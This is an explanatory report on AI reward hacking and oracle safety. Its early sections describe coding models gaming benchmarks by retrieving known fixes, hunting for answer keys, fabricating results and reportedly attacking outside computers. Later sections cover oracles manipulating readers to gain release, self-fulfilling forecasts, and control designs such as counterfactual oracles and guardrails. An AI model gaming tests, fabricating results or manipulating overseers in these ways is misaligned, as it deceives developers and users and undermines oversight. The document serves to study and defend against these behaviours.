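The best measurements of this problem come from software. A typical benchmark gives an AI system a real project as it was before its programmers fixed a bug, along with a description of the bug. The system tries to fix it, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. The benchmark's designers expect the system to read the code and reason about it, but a system can also pass by finding and copying the programmers' own fix, which often still exists somewhere.

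Suppose an AI can try to pass the tests by honest work or by the shortcut of searching for the existing repair. A reward for passing favours whichever is more likely to pass. On an easy task, honest work might pass 90% of the time and the shortcut only 20%. On a hard task, honest work might pass only 5% of the time, which would make the same shortcut four times as likely to succeed. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why shortcuts should be most common on the hardest problems.

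Researchers usually call this reward hacking, which is specification gaming by a system that learns from scores. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), reviews the evidence. The measurements come from METR, which tests AI systems; Cursor, which makes coding software; and Transluce, which studied transcripts of real coding sessions.

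| Measurement | Systems and tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Leading models, with no instruction against cheating | Reward hacking in 80% of attempts |
| METR, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of a test called MirrorCode | Attempted reward hacking in about 80% of attempts |
| Cursor, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs | 63% of successful repairs retrieved a known solution |
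| Transluce, August 2026 | Coding sessions with real users | Severe misconduct in nearly 2% of sessions |

These percentages are not comparable. The first two are shares of all attempts, while Cursor's is a share of successes only. Cursor had another AI model judge the 731 attempts it examined, so some verdicts may be wrong. Transluce's figure covers only flagrant or highly consequential cases, including false claims of success, in work people wanted done. It is probably the best indication of what an ordinary user might encounter, while the others show what can happen on hard, scored tests.

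In the 2025 experiment, METR also tested whether different instructions would reduce the cheating. The system still cheated 80 percent of the time when asked not to cheat, 70 percent when asked not to reward hack, and 70 percent when told that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95 percent. The differences may be partly chance, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem.

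Another example comes from a test in which people wanted only answers. Rogero describes Anthropic's analysis of how Claude Opus 4.6 performed on BrowseComp, a test that gives the system access to the internet. In some runs, the model worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. An answer obtained this way can be correct, but it is no use for measuring what the testers wanted to measure.

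Shortcuts can make an AI system's abilities very hard to estimate. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The second figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test.

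The lower figure suggests that hard answers don't always require unforeseen means. Even with every detected shortcut counted as a failure, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 11 hours. It might have done better if it had worked honestly on the tasks where it cheated. At this level of difficulty, systems seem to take shortcuts because shortcuts are available and often work, not because they can't succeed otherwise.

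According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged similar behaviour in its system card for GPT-5.6, the document in which it describes the model's risks. The card reports cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Fabricating a result is a different problem from copying a repair, which gives a good answer obtained in the wrong way. A fabricated result is a bad answer, and anyone who repeats the experiment can expose it.

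### Looking for an answer that is not there

Gui tested what models do when there is no existing answer to find. The study gave nine coding models 20 repairs from three large software projects, including the Linux operating system, and ran each model three times on each repair. Models solved these tasks only some of the time. Gui cut off the network, let the models read files but not change them, and removed everything after the fault from the projects' history. All the models had the same tools and instructions, so differences between them should reflect their training.

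Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer at some point. Typically a model began with honest work and, when it got stuck, looked for the real repair, first in the project's own records and then, if that failed, elsewhere on the computer. These attempts were rare on easy problems and most common on the hardest. Gui's definition of cheating was fairly generous to the models, since it excluded routine browsing of a project's history and remembering code seen in training.

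A calculation of the odds cannot fully explain this, because the chance of finding the answer in Gui's tests was zero, though the models could not have known that at first. Gui attributes the habit to training in environments where the answer was sometimes left accessible. He calls it a learned shortcut and denies that it is a sign of intelligence.

Other evidence also suggests that training plays a role in shortcuts. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of longer programming projects, cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent. If shortcuts came from intelligence alone, more capable models should take them more often, but Rogero finds mixed results. Cursor found that more capable models generally do take more shortcuts, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Another benchmark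 found the same pattern, except for Claude, while *SpecBench* found less reward hacking in more capable models.

This weakens the version of the argument in which powerful thinking by itself leads to unforeseen means, but it does not make the third premise false. Developers currently produce powerful searches by rewarding correct answers. If that method also teaches systems to look for shortcuts, then nobody yet knows how to keep such a search within its intended bounds. The problem would then be a practical one, and better training might remove it.

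A system can also exploit a poor measure of success without planning or acting. Rogero recalls a 2018 study of programs trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, the programs learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, and they did much worse on scans from other hospitals. Such a program only outputs answers, so its errors are bad answers and involve no novel means, whereas the coding models went looking for things.

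Most of the searches in these tests were limited to files that the models already had permission to read. But in July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked the computers of several outside organisations, apparently to cheat on tests. That is much closer to what Bostrom described, since the developers had asked only for good results on a test.

The implications of these findings for real research are less clear. Most of the measurements come from coding tasks, although *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also tests five other settings. Unlike almost all benchmarks, an unsolved problem has no answer key for a system to find. The remaining shortcuts are to fool a weak checker or to acquire more resources. Mathematicians who use Lean have a checker that is very hard to fool, but a biologist whose AI system reports a promising result may have to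 wait months to find out how the system reached it.

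## Answers that act through the people who use them

Suppose developers kept a system's search inside its own computer, so that it never attacked another machine or copied someone else's repair. Its answers would still reach people, who might publish them, build from them or follow the advice in them. A system that can only print text can therefore still change the world by novel means, through what its readers do.

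### Text as a way of acting

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Advanced nonagent* divides what an agent does into five steps: it observes the world, models it, forecasts the effects of possible actions, chooses the action with the best expected effects, and carries it out. Removing all of such a program's connections except a text display, and treating the text as suggestions, might seem to turn it into an oracle, but it would still be an agent because of how it chooses its output. It would pick the text with the best expected effects, just as it might have picked the movements of a robot arm, and its readers would be part of the environment it acted on.

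A program whose goal is to save lives might be able to print one of two plans. Plan A would save 1,000 people, but it is dull and complicated, so there is only a 10% chance that anyone will follow it. Plan B would save 300, and its alarming tone makes people 90% likely to follow it. Printing plan A saves 100 people on average and printing plan B saves 270, so the program prints plan B, even though nobody asked it to frighten people.

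Arbital describes an alternative called a planning oracle. The ordinary agent maximises E[U | do(π)], where do(π) means that it prints the plan π and U is the value of what follows. The planning oracle maximises E[U | do(π), people follow π]. Because this expected value is calculated as if people will follow the plan, a persuasive tone doesn't raise it, and the program prints plan A. This removes the reason to manipulate people into following a plan, but it doesn't make the plan itself harmless.

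*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) explains that the main argument for an oracle's safety is usually that it can influence the world only through its user. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) test that argument against a deliberately pessimistic model. Their oracle maximises a reward and would get the most reward by escaping from its computer. They assume that at least one of the texts it could print would eventually lead people to release it, whether by trickery, bribery, blackmail or some subtle effect on events. An intelligent enough oracle would then print that text, whatever question it was asked.

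Armstrong and O'Rourke say that nobody knows how easily a machine could manipulate people through answers alone. They mention informal experiments in which a person playing the oracle surprisingly often persuaded another person to let it out. They also describe news programs that keep their audience by reinforcing its opinions as very weak manipulative oracles. Neither example is much evidence of what would happen in a careful laboratory. The model is still useful, because a design that is safe even when a manipulative answer exists does not depend on its readers' ability to resist manipulation.

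*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, an older post by a writer who signs as Steve and that no longer reflects his thinking, defends a simple rule that general AI systems may only put pixels on a screen. Outside auditors might be able to verify compliance, which would be much harder for a rule about how much impact an agent may have. But Steve assumed that somebody had already made the oracle's answers honest. A commenter objected that nobody knows how to build an oracle that isn't secretly an agent. The rule still seems worth having because it limits what a machine can do without people's help, but it doesn't limit how the machine chooses its words.

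### Harmful plans without a harmful planner

A planning oracle that isn't trying to persuade anyone could still produce a dangerous plan. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Wentworth describes a ranked list of cancer plans, in which most plans that would work involve gaining resources in ways that harm people. These plans would be just as dangerous if a hospital carried them out instead of a machine. Wentworth's reason is that it takes little information to describe a plan in which something keeps working out what it needs and getting it, but a great deal to describe one that also respects all human values, because those values are complicated. If a requirement takes k bits to specify, only about one in 2^k plans chosen without regard to it will meet it. For a 10-bit requirement, that is about one in 1,000.

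But no real system picks at random from all possible plans. A language model has learned from human writing, so the plans it suggests first are probably ones that people might have suggested, with most of the usual restraints built in. The counting argument is therefore weak for ordinary requests, but it gets stronger as people push the system to find plans unlike their own, which they have to do to get novel answers.

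In the dialogue, Raemon considers whether people could read the plans and refuse the bad ones, and gives two reasons this might fail. People may be unable to tell which plans are harmful, and they may have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Wentworth adds that people tend to imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable.

Made-up numbers show how much depends on that guess. Suppose reviewers always recognise a harmless plan and mistakenly approve 1% of harmful ones.

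| Share of workable plans that are harmless | Harmless plans approved, out of 1,000 | Harmful plans approved | Share of approved plans that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| One in 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

The same reviewers do very well in one case and very badly in the other. Raemon notes that training the oracle to produce only plans that seem reasonable might not help either, because it could favour harmful plans that look good to a reviewer.

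Software could do some of the reviewing, but *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no program can judge every agent correctly. Suppose a program f always stops and declares any agent safe or unsafe. Someone can then write an agent that runs f on itself and does the opposite, behaving badly if f calls it safe and well if f calls it unsafe, so f is wrong about that agent. The proof does not show that f would be wrong about plans that people actually want, and it does not apply to a reviewer that may answer "unsure". According to the paper, allowing that answer only moves the difficulty to deciding which agents the reviewer can handle. That is a serious problem for anyone who needs a verdict on every agent, but people choosing a cancer plan can reject many harmless plans as long as a good one remains.

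Such results about programs matter here because a plan for a hard task may have to contain one. A long comment on the dialogue explains why. In biology, what to do next depends on how the last experiment turned out. If each experiment had ten possible results, a complete written plan for 20 experiments in a row would need 10^20 branches, and many would depend on ideas that nobody forms until they see a surprising result. According to the comment, an oracle asked for such a plan can respond in only four ways:

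- It reports that it found no plan.
- It runs out of time or memory.
- It gives a plan that includes running a reasoning program, which decides what to do as results come in.
- It asks for new observations at every stage and gives one step at a time, which people may not understand.

The first two responses are useless. If the plan includes a reasoning program, people have to make sure that program is safe, and they can't do that by reading the rest of the plan. If the oracle gives one step at a time, it is directing the project and people are carrying out its instructions. The commenter conceded that cancer might be an exception, because a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

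Other participants tested the idea by asking whether a perfect chess book could help a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world's strongest player. One was sure it could not, because the beginner would still calculate slowly and overlook captures. Another suggested that half a page would be enough if its author could predict every move Carlsen would make. The half-page would fail as soon as Carlsen played a move the author had not predicted, so fixed instructions work best where nothing responds to them.

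Ngo objected that the same argument would wrongly imply that chess programs are dangerous. This refutes the claim that hard searches always lead to dangerous plans. One reply was that programmers can describe every option a chess program has, and all of them are legal moves, so none is harmful however the program ranks them. The plan-space argument still holds when an answer may describe anything people could do. A proof for Lean to check is as harmless as a chess move, but a plan for curing cancer may not be. Ngo also argued that agents might do such tasks better but not be needed to do them well, so developers who select systems for good results would not necessarily end up with agents. The dialogue does not settle whether this is true of curing cancer.

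### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast seems safer than a plan because it recommends nothing. But people react to forecasts, and their reactions can decide what happens.

In a hypothetical example, a bank's customers read an AI system's forecast of the probability of a bank run. If the forecast is below 0.5, most customers leave their money in the bank, and the probability of a run is 0.05. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, many rush to withdraw, and the probability is 0.99. The system's score is its squared error, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a run and 0 for no run. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

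| Published forecast | True probability once people have read it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.1100 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.1620 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 are both calibrated, meaning that the event happens as often as the forecast says. For a calibrated forecast the formula reduces to p(1 − p), which is largest at one half and shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain. The forecast of 0.99 therefore has about a fifth of the error of the forecast of 0.05, and a forecaster that chooses whichever forecast will score best causes the run. It can do this without malice or deception, and its record would be excellent.

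In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the name "performative" to predictions that influence what they predict. In one of their examples, a bank judges a borrower to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. They also point to traffic forecasts, which change the routes drivers take, and crime forecasts, which change where police go.

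They distinguish two standards that a predictive model could meet. Let D(θ) be the data that result when people use a model with settings θ. A performatively optimal model has the lowest expected error on D(θ) across all choices of θ, so making the world easier to predict can help a model meet this standard. A performatively stable model has the lowest expected error possible on the data that its own use produces, with those data held fixed. In the bank example, 0.05 and 0.99 are both stable, but only 0.99 is optimal.

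The difference matters because common training methods aim at stability. Many companies repeatedly retrain a model on what happened after they used the last version. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a stable model if the error function is suitably curved and the world doesn't react too strongly to small changes in the model. The bank's customers react too strongly for this proof to apply, since a tiny change in the forecast at one half sets off a run, but retraining still converges. A forecaster that starts below one half moves to 0.05 and stays there, and one that starts higher moves to 0.99. The starting forecast determines the final one, regardless of which outcome scores better.

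A forecaster that aims for the best score can also become dishonest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a smoother version of the bank example, in which a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 makes the true probability of a run match the forecast. The lowest expected squared error comes from forecasting that a run is certain, which raises its true probability to about 0.95. The expected error is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9.

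Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the report does affect the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, under fairly mild assumptions. For questions with two possible outcomes, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, but these rules must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. For three or more outcomes, no rule can do this in general. In their simulations of 948 randomly generated situations with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was off by 0.10 on average, measured as a distance between probability distributions. The situations were simple and artificial, so this number is only a rough guide.

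Checking forecasts against results would not necessarily reveal that the forecasts had influenced those results. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape events while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

Most forecasting systems learn from historical data that they cannot influence, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a system could still come to choose forecasts for their effects. The system might search among possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. People might keep the forecasters with the best records and drop the rest, as a market does. A system trained on history might continue to optimize for accuracy in a setting where it can detect its influence. Or developers might build powerful systems by some method other than the usual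 small adjustments. The second could happen even with simple systems. If a newspaper tried ten forecasters, each for a different bank, and kept the most accurate, it could easily end up with one whose forecasts cause bank runs.

### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two kinds of oracle that would be safe even in their pessimistic model. The counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody sees its answer:

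1. People ask for a quantity F that they will later be able to measure, such as a company's profit, and the oracle outputs a number o.
2. With a small probability, a random "erasure" event E hides the answer from everyone.
3. If E happens, an automatic system waits until F is known and gives the oracle a reward S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.
4. If E does not happen, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read o.

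The reward is I × S(F, o), where I equals 1 if the answer was erased and 0 otherwise. A text that persuades people to release the oracle earns the oracle nothing, because the reward is zero whenever people read the answer. The oracle maximizes its expected reward by setting o to E[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. If customers who see no forecast stay calm, the oracle reports 0.05 for the bank, and publishing that number keeps them calm.

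Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. For that company, only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true, and the network's training did not reward finding it. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that were erased before anyone saw them, but not for published ones.

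This inaccuracy can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can use to prevent the predicted harm. A counterfactual oracle can tell them that a dam will burst if they hear no warning, and they can then repair the dam. The paper also describes a variant in which erasure happens only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

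The drawback is that an answer is only as good as the measurement people would have made without it. If they ask whether a treatment will work, somebody has to test it whenever the answer is erased, or the oracle has nothing to predict. The automatic scoring system must be impossible to manipulate. People must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle could predict that they would, it would base its answer on a world in which they read the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the influence the design was supposed to remove.

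The low-bandwidth oracle uses a simpler precaution. It can only choose from a list of answers that people have already judged safe, or send messages too short to do damage. Its reward can depend on what happens after people read the answer. For example, people who want to know which of m shares will perform best next week can set the oracle's reward to (m − r)/(m − 1), where r is the chosen share's rank at the end of the week. The oracle then earns 1 for choosing the best share and 0 for the worst. People can also ask which research project to fund. They would fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they judge its choice to have turned out.

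Each question has to be a separate episode, with its reward settled before the next begins. Otherwise the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. Two oracles could also split such a message between them. For example, people who consider five bits safe might ask two oracles for five bits each, because choosing among 1,024 answers takes ten bits. If they can't check one half without the other, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both released.

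Even a short answer can make itself true. If people ask the low-bandwidth oracle whether there will be a run on the bank, "yes" is right 99% of the time and "no" only 95%. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the oracle gives it.

For getting surprising answers, a more important limitation is that an oracle choosing from a list people wrote can identify the best of their ideas but cannot give them a new one. A counterfactual oracle can produce answers of any length, but it needs an automatic checker for whatever it writes, which makes it much better suited to finding proofs than drugs.

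Hudson discusses a third approach, which is to ask what would happen under each action people might take in response. Each question fixes the response, so the forecast can't change it. But people then compare the forecasts to choose an action, so the forecaster can influence which one they choose. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of a good result and another has 25%. A common rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, people choose the first action, and its expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives that action a 20% chance, they choose the other, whose result is more predictable, and its expected score is higher, at −0.56.

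Hudson's remedy is to use two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the other's. Making the outcome more predictable would raise both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it, but either can gain by correcting the other's false forecast. The proof assumes that both know the true probabilities. In experiments with a toy problem, this kind of training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive to manipulate.

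### An AI that estimates what is true

The designs above start with a system that already pursues a reward, and are meant to make honest answers earn the most reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want to train a system that has no goals. Their Scientist AI would develop theories that explain its data and use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. They hope it could speed up research, check other AI systems' actions in advance, and help people build more capable AI safely. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, they suggest asking it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect, much like the counterfactual oracle.

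Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, launched a nonprofit called LawZero to build the system (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, June 2025). In August 2025, LawZero announced a grant from the Gates Foundation (LawZero, 2025). The main result since then is a mathematical safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026). It specifies what the system would have to be like but does not present a working one.

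The argument starts with how chatbots are trained. A chatbot learns to continue human writing, including writing that expresses human drives, and then learns to produce answers that people approve of. In that second step, developers select text for its effect on readers, and one familiar result is flattery. The Scientist AI's training data would instead separate facts from claims. If a Flat Earth Society web page states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data would record only that the society said so. During training, the system would also have to estimate whether the claim is true, since its truth is one possible explanation of why somebody made it. The aim is for the system to learn why people say things without learning to say them itself.

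The system is trained to estimate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that each statement should have given a neutral starting point and a fixed set of data. The training error is zero only when the system's estimates match this posterior. Developers must not reward the system, or choose between versions of it, based on anything that happened after people read its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. In the bank example, the forecaster would never be rewarded for accurately predicting a run that it had caused. The run could appear in the data for a later system, but only as one more event to explain.

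The system can still predict the effects of its own answers. Before publishing a forecast q, a separate program checks whether the system would still estimate q given that people had read q. For the bank, both 0.05 and 0.99 pass. The separate program then has to choose between them by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast that makes harm less likely, here 0.05. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this arrangement would find the prediction of 10.5 for the imaginary company, because it takes readers into account. Someone still has to decide which self-fulfilling forecast is better, but because the rule is written down, people can audit that decision.

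A guardrail provides a further check. The system estimates how much an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), compared with giving no answer, and the guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. If the probability of a run is 0.05 without an answer, publishing 0.99 would raise the log-odds from about −2.9 to 4.6, so the guardrail would withhold that answer under almost any reasonable limit.

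The guardrail is useful only if the system's own estimates of harm are honest. A system is dangerous if its answers would cause too much harm even with the guardrail in place. The central theorem states that the chance of training producing a dangerous system is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous systems among randomly initialised systems with about the same training error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes only a few lines, so the theorem's usefulness depends on whether C and R are small.

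Bengio and colleagues use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to suggest why R might be tiny. For 100 users to be seriously harmed, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If one system in 100 would make any particular misjudgement, and the misjudgements were independent, the share of systems that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

The independence is hard to accept, because a system with a hidden goal would make all 10,000 misjudgements for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues stress that the number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not need independence. They argue that training on a fixed set of data contains no signal that would lead towards a hidden goal, so C should be small too. This is plausible, and it does distinguish their approach from training that rewards results. But they acknowledge that neither C nor R can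 be calculated in practice. Finding many dangerous systems with similar training errors would refute the claim, but failing to find any would not prove it.

Critics say the 2025 proposal draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. They argue that a program that only grades chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone makes the move it grades highest. Defenders appeal to the selection criterion, because the grades would be the same whatever people meant to do with them. They add that the more a system's training depends on long-term, real-world results, the more likely it is to become an agent. This makes agency a matter of degree, and the Scientist AI would be near the safe end. It could lose some of that advantage if it needed far more computing power to be equally capable.

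Another difficulty, raised on Arbital, is that a system that only estimates probabilities might be unable to decide what to think about next, which would make it safe but useless. To address this, the 2026 design includes an "explainer" that suggests intermediate statements for the system to evaluate, such as the steps of a proof sketch. Nobody has yet shown that this works as well as the goal-directed reasoning of current models. Bengio and colleagues also concede that part of the system could contain knowledge, or even a goal, that never appears in those statements, though they argue that acting on it would usually increase the training error.

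The plan-space argument also applies to honest systems. If people ask which plan is most likely to cure cancer, a truthful answer may be a harmful plan. They can also ask how likely the plan is to cause harm, and a reliable estimate would help them review it much better, but someone still has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole AI alignment problem, but they think a guardrail can work with a less perfect one. This seems right if the guardrail reviews a few proposals from people. It is more doubtful if another program searches millions of plans for one that passes, because the search is likely to find a plan whose harm the definition doesn't cover.

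Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that building honesty into AI would also make it safe. LawZero, his own organisation, makes narrower claims. Its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the theorem covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor as a component. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls. LawZero is already researching agents built on the predictor.

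## Laboratories where AI both proposes and runs experiments

Most safeguards for answer-only systems assume that somebody reads an answer before acting on it. An autonomous laboratory can remove that step, because software chooses an experiment, machines run it, and the results determine the next choice. Such laboratories are attractive because they can work faster. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that progress in much of the life sciences is limited by how quickly people can repeat experiments, and that autonomous laboratories could remove this limit.

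### From one question to the next

Such a system is usually called a robot scientist. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes a cycle in which the system generates hypotheses from existing knowledge, designs physical experiments to test them, runs those experiments with laboratory robots, and interprets the results. The cycle has seven steps if we also count the initial question, the instructions for the machines, and the choice of the next question.

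At each step, the system may be free to choose what to write (freedom of content) or what happens in the laboratory (freedom of action). The examples in the table come from a 2026 study of yeast.

| Step | Example | Kind of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which nutrients change how well yeast resists a poison? | Content |
| Hypothesis | Extra arginine makes yeast more sensitive to caffeine | Content |
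| Experiment design | Doses of arginine and caffeine, with another nutrient as a control | Content |
| Machine instructions | How much liquid goes into each well of a plate | Content until a machine runs them |
| Execution | Robots mix the liquids and grow the yeast for 20 hours | Action |
| Interpretation | A program compares the growth curves | Content |
| Next question | Which other substance might matter? | Content, which leads to the next action |

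Only execution changes anything in the laboratory, but machine instructions are a borderline case between answers and actions. A file that assigns five microlitres to a certain well is an answer while a technician is reading it, and the same file becomes an action when a robot runs it.

### AI proposals and human bench work

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built a system called Robin that reads the scientific literature and analyses data, while people do the physical work. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the system to suggest treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

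Given the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it, and ranked ways of testing drugs against those mechanisms. It chose to look for drugs that help a layer of cells behind the retina swallow more debris. It then reviewed about 400 papers and proposed 30 existing drugs.

Researchers tested the five highest-ranked candidates. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. One drug, Y-27632, made the cells swallow more beads. Robin then suggested an experiment to see which genes the drug affected, and proposed more drugs. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma, worked best of the ten drugs in the next round.

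The size of ripasudil's effect depended on who analysed the data. Both analyses showed that the drug helped, but Robin found a very large 7.5-fold increase, while a person found a modest 1.75-fold increase. An analyst has to decide which signals come from single living cells and which from debris, and Robin's choices vary between runs. Robin can run ten analyses and look for a consensus, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake that all ten share.

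Robin had a lot of freedom in what it proposed but very little in how it acted. It couldn't operate the equipment, and it wrote outlines of experiments instead of exact protocols. Ghareeb and colleagues noticed that it almost always called its software tools in the same order, so they replaced the agent with a fixed workflow. The fixed version could still suggest a drug that nobody had considered, which makes it a good example of novel answers without novel means.

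The novelty of the answer is debatable. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 improved the same process in cells from human donors. FutureHouse knew of nobody who had proposed this class of drugs for the dry form of the disease, but it conceded that the finding was not yet a "move-37" moment, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. The version published in *Nature* in May 2026 includes a stranger suggestion. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025, since updated) reports that Robin proposed changing the cells' daily rhythm with KL001, an experimental drug that nobody has used in humans.

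Google's Co-Scientist appeared in *Nature* on the same day. Its AI agents criticise, rank and rewrite hypotheses in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory tests of the system's ideas for treating acute myeloid leukaemia. Cancer specialists chose five drugs from its 30 highest-ranked suggestions, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. One of these, binimetinib, had already shown limited success in a trial with patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment.

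In a later, harder test, Co-Scientist had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, without feedback from specialists. Experts picked three candidates from its list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against a line of non-leukaemia cells. But two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the non-leukaemia cells, so it may be useful against only some forms of the disease. Three successes out of five in the earlier test and one out of three in this one are too few to establish a success rate, though ideas without earlier evidence plausibly fail more often.

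Co-Scientist did well in two other fields. It proposed three targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. In two days, it also proposed that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses. A team had already found this experimentally but had not published it.

According to Clinical Laboratory International, a commentator named Elemento points out that the successful hypotheses from both systems largely recombine published facts. That seems right, but such hypotheses can still be useful. Nobody can read every paper on every drug, so specialists can all miss a combination of known facts.

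With Robin and Co-Scientist, only a person could introduce an unforeseen physical method. Nature Asia reports that both teams expect a scientist will always be involved. That involvement protects against some dangers, but it also means that researchers fill in the gaps in the AI's plans, as they did when they used beads instead of cell fragments.

### Robots with fixed procedures

Ross King, a computer scientist, had automated lab work long before language models could read papers. His first robot scientist, Adam, studied the genes of baker's yeast. According to *Representation of research hypotheses*, Adam's equipment included a freezer, three incubators and three robotic arms, and the robot could start about 1,000 new experiments and make more than 200,000 observations a day.

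*"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) explains that Adam kept track of competing hypotheses and chose experiments that were likely to refute many of them at once. Suppose exactly one of eight equally likely hypotheses is true. If four predict that the yeast will grow and four predict that it won't, an experiment leaves four whatever happens. If only one predicts growth, the experiment leaves one hypothesis with probability 1/8 and seven with probability 7/8. That is 6.25 on average, so the even split is much more informative.

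However, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that people had engineered Adam's model of yeast, its tests, its range of possible experiments and its hardware in advance. Adam could find an answer its builders did not know, but it could not invent a new kind of experiment.

King's second robot, Eve, was for drug discovery. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have since combined it with language models, according to Wik (2026) in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. The resulting study, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*.

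The system began with a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast. One program looked for patterns in them and another linked the patterns to measured levels of amino acids, which produced 1,933 hypotheses. The system selected hypotheses with the strongest links, and then three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with its own task, prepared the experiments:

1. One wrote several versions of an experimental plan, using a description of the laboratory's methods and limits.
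2. Another picked the best version, partly for safety.
3. The last translated that version into a structured file. A program checked the file against the hypothesis and the laboratory's limits, and could send it back up to three times.

Other software turned the file into a layout for the plate and instructions for the robots.

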